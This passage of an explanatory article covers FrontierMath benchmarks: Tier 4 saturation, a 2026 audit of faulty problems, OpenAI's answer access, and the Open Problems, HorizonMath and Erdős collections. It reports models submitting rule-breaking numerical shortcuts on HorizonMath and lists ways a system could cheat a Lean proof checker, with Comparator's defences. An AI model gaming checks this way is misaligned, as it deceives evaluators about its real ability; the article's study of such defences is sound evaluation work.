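| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| AI co-mathematician | May 2026 | 48% | 23 of 48 |
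| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. The AI co-mathematician, a Google system built from AI agents, had no limit on tokens or on calls to the underlying model, so its score isn't directly comparable with nearby scores. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes an otherwise strict test, in which Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves and the developers never saw them. Software faults also lowered some models' scores. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 39 failures on Tier 4 were connection errors that persisted through at least ten retries.

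Fable's 88% comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. henry gives 90.2%, a difference of only one answer on a 41-problem test.

Astra also solved the one problem no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated a little over fourteen months after launch. This was sooner than even people who anticipated rapid progress had expected. A few months earlier, HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* had reported that Epoch AI's team expected FrontierMath to saturate within a year or two.

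### The audit of June 2026

Between May and June 2026, the best Tier 4 score rose from 48% to 88%, partly because models improved and partly because Epoch AI had found that a large share of the problems were faulty.

Smaller errors had surfaced earlier. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of one Tier 4 problem and another in the program that marked a second. Five model configurations had solved the second problem but received credit only after the program was fixed. One of the public sample problems was also misstated. Several models had correctly answered it as written, with 281,718,171,540, but were marked wrong because the official answer was for the problem its author had meant to ask.

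The larger review began after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to henry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspect problems, and mathematicians then examined each one. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were correct. It published the corrected set, version 2, on 12 June.

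| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

After the audit, one model's Tier 4 score rose from 35% (17 of 48 problems) to 73% (30 of 41). If none of its 17 original correct answers were on the seven removed problems, removing them would have raised its score to 17 of 41, or 41%. Another twelve correct answers, one for each repaired problem, would have brought it to 29 of 41, or 71%. The thirtieth correct answer must have come from somewhere else, most likely from ordinary variation between runs. Removing and repairing problems could therefore account for nearly all of the 38-point rise.

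The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling for the old Tier 4. If all 19 faulty problems were in the private set and none could be scored correctly, only 29 of the 48 were sound, and a perfect solver would have got about 60%. Google's AI co-mathematician answered 23 correctly, which appeared to leave 52 points of headroom but may have left only about 12. The true ceiling was probably somewhat higher, since some of the errors may not have affected scoring. Epoch AI said in May that about a third of the problems had fatal errors, but in June it corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

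In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times to count the problems it could solve at least once, and published the result as *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Repeated attempts help when a model solves a problem only occasionally, but not when the answer key is wrong. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect solver would have faced roughly the same limit.

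Epoch AI had looked for errors from the beginning. In 2024 it reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and estimated that about one in twenty needed correcting. The true figure was about eight times higher, probably because a reviewer who has not solved a problem can find a flawed solution plausible, and a thorough check takes nearly as long as solving the problem, which can mean days. By 2026, models could produce independent solutions cheaply, and mathematicians could focus on the problems where those solutions disagreed with the official answer. FrontierMath's errors were therefore hardest to find when its scores were low and looked most informative.

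Using models to find errors may incline reviewers to accept the answers those models propose. But the mathematicians made the final decisions, and later results support their corrections. For every Tier 4 problem, at least one model has now matched the official answer. These answers are too large to guess, so a model would almost never match a wrong one by chance.

### What OpenAI could see

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rivals scored around 2%. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), it then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all of the problems and solutions. Critics asked whether the company had used this material to prepare its model.

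Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that a benchmark of this quality needed substantial resources and that it had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions. It could see the statements and solutions, except for 50 questions that Epoch AI held out for independent testing. Both organisations said they had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

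Outsiders can't easily verify a verbal promise, and a developer that doesn't train on the problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its harness. Suspicion grew in April 2025, when Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that nobody had published scores on the holdout, and that the set Epoch AI labelled "private" was not the one it kept from OpenAI.

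Differences in the models and test conditions could explain these gaps without a leak, though they don't rule one out. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3, and a later note on the forum post suggests that it had also used its best internal version of o3-mini. Epoch AI added that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290.

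Tests on the withheld problems are better evidence. By March 2026, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It could also see 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the withheld problems and the others.

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
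| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The first row shows the pattern one would expect if access helped, and the second shows the reverse, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro had also done relatively well on withheld problems the previous autumn. It solved eight problems across two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The comparison for the lower tiers is harder to interpret, because OpenAI could see the statements of those problems even where it lacked the solutions.

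Results from other companies weaken the suspicion further. Only OpenAI has this access, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4. Whatever advantage OpenAI had, a model can score that high on ability alone. The dispute still did lasting damage, because Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement only after a headline score had depended on it. The benchmark's pages now carry a conflict-of-interest statement.

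### Problems that somebody has already solved

Tier 4's contributors told Research in Poland (2025) that no one person could solve all 50 problems, because they range from number theory and topology to analysis. Astra has therefore done something on this test that no human could. But as with Humanity's Last Exam, the contributors as a group set the ceiling, so full marks only show that a system has matched them.

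A problem can be somewhat harder than anything its author could solve from scratch. The degree-19 problem's author could start from the theorem and construct a question, whereas a solver has to work out which theorem applies. Epoch AI gave authors this advantage when it asked the mathematicians at its 2025 symposium to bring problems that tested a technique from their own research. The advantage is limited, because the author still has to know the theorem and calculate the answer.

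Building on existing knowledge also means a shortcut may already be in print. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis was that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Even if a problem is kept secret, a model can still find published mathematics that helps solve it. Finding the right paper is a research skill, but a different one from inventing the argument.

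FrontierMath also grades only the final answer. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the most recently solved Tier 4 problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to the intended one. A shortcut that produced the right answer would have earned the same single point, as would a shorter proof or a more general theorem. A successor could score at most one problem higher than Astra, which is too small a difference to show that the successor is better.

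Epoch AI could write a harder fifth tier, but a mathematician would have to solve every problem in it before a model could take the test. Epoch's separate collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, does not have that requirement.

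## Unsolved problems checked by computer programs: FrontierMath Open Problems

The problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, so it has no answer key. It picked problems with a generator-verifier gap, meaning that solutions are hard to find but a program can check them.

### A grid of 446,224 signs

One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and its order is the number of rows. The rows ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+ make one of order 4, where + stands for 1 and − for −1. The second and third rows, for example, agree only in the first and last positions.

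The order of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4, but nobody has proved it. *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026) describes two old construction methods. One generalises a method of James Joseph Sylvester and combines Hadamard matrices of orders m and n into one of order mn. The other, due to Raymond Paley, uses a number q that is a prime or a power of a prime, and gives a matrix of order q + 1 or 2(q + 1), depending on the remainder when q is divided by 4.

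Neither recipe produces a matrix of order 668. Paley's would need q to be 667 or 333, but neither is a prime power (667 = 23 × 29 and 333 = 9 × 37). Sylvester's would need two smaller matrices whose orders multiply to 668. The only candidates are 2 × 334 and 4 × 167, and neither 334 nor 167 is a multiple of 4. Later methods filled many other gaps, but 668 remained the smallest unsettled order for about twenty years (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026, *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*).

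Trying every grid is hopeless, because the number of ways to fill 446,224 positions with two signs has more than 134,000 digits. Mathematicians therefore look for matrices with a repeating structure. The matrix that settled the question has a border four entries wide, and four sequences of 166 signs each determine the rest. Those 664 signs still allow about 10²⁰⁰ combinations. When one multiplies each sequence, entry by entry, by a shifted copy of itself and adds up the products, the four totals must sum to −4 for every possible shift.

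Checking the finished matrix requires none of this theory. A program compares all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications. An ordinary computer can do this in moments, and the mathematical physicist Ion Nechita did it on a phone with about 20 lines of Python (Nechita (2026), *New Hadamard matrices*).

### Choosing the problems

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sets out the selection rules. Working mathematicians propose problems that remain unsolved after serious attempts, interest other mathematicians, and have solutions a program can check. An editorial board of three mathematicians (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) then reviews each proposal and rejects those that are too minor. Epoch AI also excludes problems that mathematicians generally believe have no solution.

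The problems in FrontierMath Open Problems are considered difficult because people have failed to solve them, and they are not selected for being ones that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam did select questions that way, which concentrated faulty questions in its final set. Epoch AI sorts the FrontierMath problems into four tiers by how much a solution would matter.

| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot set |
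|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but is not a priority for a large research programme. | Construct a graph that improves a bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong specialist would be pleased if their typical paper solved a problem like this one. It would attract little attention outside the subfield. | Construct a family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points in an unusual number system |
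| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. | Find a polynomial whose symmetry group is M23 |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know. The result would be a candidate for one of the year's best in mathematics. | Decide whether passing a knot through itself once can untie it |

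When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one to avoid having to downgrade a problem after someone solved it.

For the pilot set, contributors also estimated how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need to have an even chance of solving each problem. Their estimates, published in Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot, ranged from one to four weeks for the easiest problem to three to ten years for the hardest. They warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. Two to four mathematicians had seriously tried the least-attempted problem, and 50 to 100 had seriously tried the most-attempted one. These counts better indicate how far a solution would go beyond existing human work.

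### Four attempts and no percentage

Epoch AI tests leading models around the time of their release. Each model makes four attempts at every problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per attempt. It can run Python, use a command line and search the web. If the verifier accepts an answer, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page. It adds the problem to the main chart once a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

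A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing all four attempts. Epoch AI also plans to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics, to see whether its standard harness understates what models can do.

Once anyone solves a problem, Epoch AI retires it, because later models could look up the published solution. Epoch AI therefore reports no percentage scores for individual systems. The benchmark can show that AI systems have reached a new level but, unusually for a test with headroom, it gives no credit to a second model that could have solved the same problem. The pilot announcement recommends drawing conclusions about what AI has achieved, for example that it has solved several moderately interesting problems but has not yet produced a major advance.

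Problems that ask for a new record are also retired. After a system breaks the record, Epoch AI may keep testing models on the new one, but by default it does not count the new target as part of the benchmark, because people will have put less effort into beating it. For Hadamard matrices, Egan and colleagues list 95 orders up to 10,000 that are still open, the smallest of which is 2,396. These offer plenty of further targets, but none has been the smallest open order for twenty years, as 668 was.

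### The first solution

The pilot began in early 2026 with 14 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the "warm-up" versions, which had known solutions, but made little progress on the open ones, so the test had a complete floor effect at that stage. Sometimes the models identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

Epoch AI added two problems in February, including order 668. In March it dropped a problem that an AI system had already solved, after concluding that no solution to it would merit publication on its own. Also in March, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to obtain the first solution that Epoch AI counted, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

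The problem concerned hypergraphs, each of which is a set of points together with a list of groups of those points. For any choice of groups, some number of points belong to exactly one of the chosen groups. The aim is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, each in at least one group, such that this number never exceeds n. For n = 2, three points are possible, with the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Choosing either group alone gives a count of two. Choosing both also gives two, because points 2 and 3 are counted but point 1 belongs to both groups and is not.

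Will Brian and Paul Larson had a general method for building such hypergraphs and conjectured in 2019 that a better one existed. The task was to write a program that beats the known bound by a constant factor for every n from 15 up. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's estimate that an expert would need one to three months. Brian confirmed the AI's solution. He had previously wondered whether its approach might work but thought it would be hard to carry out.

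Epoch AI then ran other models on the problem, four times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed every time. If the last three models had Opus 4.6's one-in-four success rate, the probability of all twelve attempts failing would have been about 3%. An open problem can therefore still separate systems after someone has solved it, as long as the systems can't look up the solution.

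In July, however, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. The conjecture was only seven years old, so it would also have failed the lowest tier's ten-year condition. The decision may well be right, but it weakens one of the benchmark's main attractions. Epoch AI had presented the pilot as a way to record how interesting the problems were before AI solved them, so that nobody could belittle a solution afterwards. By the end of July, it had dropped two problems that AI systems had solved, judging both too minor.

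### Fifty problems

In the spring, the set had 15 problems. The blog post *Moderately Interesting* counted four in the lowest tier, five rated as solid results, three as major advances and three as breakthroughs. Only the hypergraph problem had been solved. On 31 July, Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems.

By mid-August, AI systems, or people working with them, had solved problems in each of the three lower tiers, including the hypergraph problem. In the "solid result" tier, David Turturean proved a result in July about the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object in number theory, mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro. The problem solved in the "major advance" tier concerned the group M23. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve the algebraic relations between them. For a typical polynomial of degree 23, the group contains all 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements,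 but M23 contains only 10,200,960. M23 is one of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic, and it was the last of them for which nobody had found a polynomial with rational coefficients, until a team of mathematicians working with AI found one.

On 12 August the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, along with matrices for the eleven other orders below 2,000 that had been open. Bloom had predicted in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that solutions would come in batches as new models arrived, with long quiet periods between them.

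Epoch AI hopes that the collection will provide a "denominator" for such results. AI companies publicise the problems that their models solve, and a fixed list should also show how many they fail to solve. But the list has changed, and in June Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website. Outsiders can see which problems remain open, but not how hard anyone has tried to solve them with AI.

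### Who solved it?

Until September, Epoch AI credited AI only with solutions that a system obtained autonomously and credited humans with the rest. On 11 August it marked M23 as solved by humans. To credit AI, it requires the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, and it relies heavily on what the solvers report. One member of the M23 team had said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". Another had written that people made some of the most important decisions.

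The next day, Epoch AI provisionally marked order 668 as solved by AI, although Alpöge had credited three people as well as Claude. It said it would revise this if later reports showed that the people had contributed significantly to the core ideas. Uncertainty about the division of labour thus counted in the AI's favour, whereas it had counted against the AI in the M23 case. Such a rule can give a team more credit for its AI when the team discloses less, since the M23 team had described its collaboration and Alpöge's team had published the matrices without explaining how it found them.

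Nechita welcomed the result, considered the missing explanation the only convincing criticism of it, and guessed that the method combined new ideas, a strong model, a good harness and a lot of computation. The balance between ideas and computation matters because, as Epoch AI had warned in the pilot announcement, a company might solve a problem by using a month of supercomputer time on a search, with less mathematical insight than expected. Egan and colleagues looked for traces of the method in the matrices. At five of the twelve orders, the sequences have such unusual statistical properties that the team that found the matrices had probably restricted its search to sequences of that kind. Egan and colleagues found no sign of this at order 668.

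On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously, and applied it to several existing solutions. It had seen people reach solutions by directing AI systems through many rounds of work, and they probably would not have reached them otherwise. For analyses that allow only two categories, Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions. This reverses its earlier practice, so a count of AI solutions can rise because of the rule change alone.

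The new default is reasonable for tracking what AI adds to mathematics, because people had already tried these problems without it and failed. It is less suitable for measuring what an AI system can do alone, because a joint solution shows what a particular group of people could do with the system, and a different group might have got nothing from it.

### Faulty verifiers and impossible problems

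Using unsolved problems avoids errors in the answer key, but the verifiers can still be wrong. Epoch AI tests each verifier on versions of the problem with known solutions and has both people and AI models review the code. Even so, in July it removed two problems because their verifiers would not identify correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singular points. The other was the knot problem, which the pilot announcement had used as its example of a breakthrough. Solving it requires an algorithm that answers yes or no for any knot, but a program can only check the answers for knots whose status is already known.

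By the end of July, Epoch AI had removed four of the first sixteen problems, including the two it dropped as too minor. The consequences are milder than in the earlier FrontierMath tiers, where wrong answers distorted published scores for more than a year. A faulty verifier does no harm until someone submits a solution, and mathematicians then examine that solution. Litt warns that some of the remaining verifiers may test something weaker than the original question or have a loophole that a model can find, and considers human review essential.

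Some problems probably have no solution. A program can check that a proposed object has the required properties, but it can't check a claim that no such object exists. An object may also exist but be too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI removed a problem in September because it lost confidence that a small enough counterexample existed. From rough guesses about each problem, it estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable in the required form.

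The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 30 and 45, but nobody knows the exact number. If AI systems solved 35 of the 50 problems and then made no progress for two years, the other 15 might be impossible, or they might be the hardest solvable problems in the set and the best remaining test of stronger systems. As Litt puts it, "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". If a mathematician proves that one of the objects does not exist, Epoch AI will update the set, but such proofs can take decades.

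Because a program must be able to check each answer, the problems ask for objects or algorithms, mostly in combinatorics and number theory. For example, Romik says that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would suit this format, but a proof would not. In July, Romik expected AI breakthroughs over the following year to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved in recent months and reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models. That proof was the best-known AI result of the year, but the benchmark can't include results of this kind.

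Epoch AI also accepts strong numerical evidence in place of proof. Requiring proof would make the problem set much smaller. A verifier might test an algorithm on numbers that have no known solution and are too large for a blind search. Success makes it very likely that the algorithm works in general, but does not prove it. When Epoch AI reran the hypergraph problem, it did not check whether the other successful models could also prove the general result.

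To help pay for the problems, Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. This is less troubling than OpenAI's access to the earlier FrontierMath answers, because a verifier for an unsolved problem contains no solution to memorise. But it lets a company check as many attempts as it can afford. Buyers have to tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor about any success. If they do not have to report failures, a solution could be the one success among thousands of attempts. It would still be a real discovery, but it would be little evidence of how reliably the system makes them.

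### HorizonMath

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, present a similar test called HorizonMath. It has 113 problems, ten of which people have already solved and which serve for calibration. Unlike Epoch AI, they publish their verifiers and report percentage scores. They use three kinds of problem:

- Closed-form problems ask for an exact formula for a number that people can so far only approximate.
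- Improvement problems ask for a construction that beats the best published result.
- Existence problems ask for an object that nobody has found, such as three 10 × 10 Latin squares that are all compatible with one another in a precise sense.

One closed-form problem concerns an integral from physics whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula matches the integral to 140 digits. A program that computed the integral numerically would also match those digits, but it wouldn't discover a formula.

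The instructions forbid numerical integration, truncated series, hard-coded constants and similar shortcuts. To make it harder to fit a formula to the answer, Wang and colleagues show models at most five significant figures, while the verifier generally requires twenty matching digits. A language model then checks each answer for forbidden methods, and the scores would have been very different without this check.

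| System | Accepted answers, out of 113 | Answers that matched numerically but broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex coding agent | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |

With the numerical check alone, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have scored 53% instead of 9% and finished first by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inspecting model can also wrongly accept or reject answers. Experts therefore verified all six new solutions found on the benchmark so far. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort found all six, and its other seven accepted answers were to calibration problems.

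HorizonMath nominally has plenty of headroom, but solving its problems is weaker evidence of performance beyond the best people. AI agents compiled the first list of problems from published research, and human experts narrowed it down. The integral came from a 2024 preprint that did not give a closed form, and people may have made little effort to find one since. Epoch AI's ten-year, two-team condition excludes problems like that. HorizonMath will also need replacements for its solved problems, because the formulas are now public.

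### Why Epoch AI did not use Lean

Formal proof would remove several of these limits. If solvers wrote their arguments in Lean, the set could include questions that need a general proof, without relying on numerical evidence. Epoch AI gives three reasons for writing its own verifiers instead. Many areas of mathematics don't yet have their basic concepts in Lean, and even when a problem can be stated formally, the solution may need ideas that Lean's libraries lack. Requiring Lean would also test two abilities at once, because a system might find the right argument but fail to formalise it. Epoch AI also worries that Lean is still young enough to have obscure bugs that a model could exploit.

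The second reason is the strongest. Bloom points out that formalising an argument is often much harder than finding an intuitive one that seems to work, and nobody can predict how much extra effort a solution that does not yet exist will need. The worry about bugs is less convincing, because a verifier written for a single problem gets far less testing than Lean does, and Epoch AI has already had to withdraw two. Epoch AI has since built a separate benchmark on formal proofs, and *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* lists the extra work of formalisation first among the benchmark's limitations.

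## Unsolved conjectures checked by formal proof: FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath: Open Problems can include only problems whose answers a program can check, such as a matrix or an algorithm. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI launched a second collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath Erdős, whose answers are proofs. It consists of 68 conjectures that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in the proof-checking language Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe the design and first results in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

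### Announced successes

AI systems had already solved several of Erdős's problems, but outsiders could learn little from these successes about how often such systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite four objections that Terence Tao raised in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: companies announce successes but not failures; they often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts; it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the systems; and it is unclear how much of each solution had already been published. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

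In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Its success rate would be 50% if it tried 20 problems, but only 1% if it tried 1,000.

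According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

In FrontierMath Erdős, every model gets the same problems, budget and harness, with no human help, and Epoch AI reports failures as well as successes. Because the problems were open, no model could have memorised a complete solution. A model may still succeed by combining known techniques, and experts may need a long time to judge how new the result is.

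### Writing a conjecture in Lean

One of the 68 is the Erdős–Straus conjecture. It holds that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions that each have 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. One way to write the conjecture in Lean is:

```
theorem erdos_straus :
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∃ x y z : ℕ,
    1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
    (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
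  sorry
```

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ℕ and ℚ stand for the whole numbers and the fractions. The word *sorry* marks a missing proof. A system must either supply that proof or prove the negation, that some n has no such x, y and z. Lean translates the argument into elementary logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one.

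A small slip in the statement can make a hard conjecture trivial. If someone left out the ℚ, which makes Lean treat the numbers as fractions, Lean would use whole-number division, which rounds down. Then 4/n would be 0 for every n above 4, and since 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 would also be 0, the equation would become 0 = 0. The cases n = 3 and n = 4 would be just as easy, and the kernel would accept a proof that didn't establish the original conjecture.

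The original wording can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and their variants. One problem referred to the "density" of a set, a word with several definitions. The system disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and the conjecture is still open under a third.

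Erdős often stated problems unclearly, so Bloom had plenty of practice working out the most sensible version of each for his website (Quanta Magazine, 2026). For the benchmark, he chose the version closest to the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Of the 68 Lean statements, 50 come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. At launch, Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

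### Cheating the checker

A system that can run commands on its own computer might find a way to make a false proof pass. Epoch AI therefore uses two separate environments, both without internet access. The system works in one, and only the text of its proof moves to the other, where a program called Comparator checks it. The organisation that develops Lean designed Comparator to withstand submitters who try to cheat.

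| Possible cheat | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Altering Lean, its library or the statement in the working environment | Comparator uses its own clean copies. |
| Hiding code in the proof that runs during compilation and changes the verdict | Comparator compiles the proof in a restricted sandbox and reaches its verdict outside it. |
| Proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The submitted statement must be identical to a trusted copy. |
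| Redefining a word in the statement, for instance so that every number counts as prime | Every definition behind the statement must also be identical to the trusted one. |
| Assuming the conjecture as an axiom, or leaving *sorry* in place | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms. |
| Switching off the kernel's checks or slipping past them | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again. |

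Epoch AI still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. Epoch AI says that Lean surely has bugs, but expects that they will extremely rarely allow a false proof to pass. An error in the formal statement seems the bigger danger, because Comparator can't check whether the trusted copy of the statement matches what Erdős meant.

### A conjecture that no single example can refute

Problem 1 on Bloom's list shows why proofs cover more of mathematics than checkable objects do. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be. In a set of n powers of 2, starting from 1, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ. By 1998, the best known construction had lowered this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the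 largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large the set.

To refute the conjecture, one has to show that for every positive fraction, however small, some set's largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Finding a set whose largest number was only 1% of 2ⁿ wouldn't be enough, because the fixed fraction in the conjecture might be half a percent. Both a refutation and a proof therefore need a general argument, which a program that inspects one set at a time can't verify.

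Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems need a general argument of this kind. Accepting disproofs also makes the maximum score clearer. Some of the Open Problems may be unsolvable because they require an object that doesn't exist, but a solver can still get credit for a false conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős by disproving it. A perfect solver would score 68 out of 68, unless one of the conjectures can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms. The format excludes problems that need concepts missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, unless a short definition can supply them.

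### Sixty-eight of 652

When Bloom made his selection, his website listed 1,217 Erdős problems, 652 of them unsolved. The problems vary so much that he had criticised using them to measure AI progress. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure until the website drew attention to them, and their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques.

For the benchmark, Bloom picked the open problems he considered hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them, positive or negative, had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no target number of problems and no upper limit on difficulty. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled one of these, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can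 be exactly one unit apart.

The 68 conjectures cover 65 of the website's numbered problems. One problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each. A system that proved any one of them could easily disprove the other two and gain three points from one discovery.

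Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can use Lean, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and it can delegate work to subagents.

### Two solved, then five

Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, its predecessors GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours.

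Astra also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but Epoch AI did not count it because the attempt cost $405, which was over the $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time of the run, so Epoch AI tracked spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. When Epoch AI recalculated the costs, Astra's unsuccessful attempts came to $545 to $572 each. This correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a budget display that showed about $140 left when it had actually spent the full $300.

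Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. The table combines them with the original run.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
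| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

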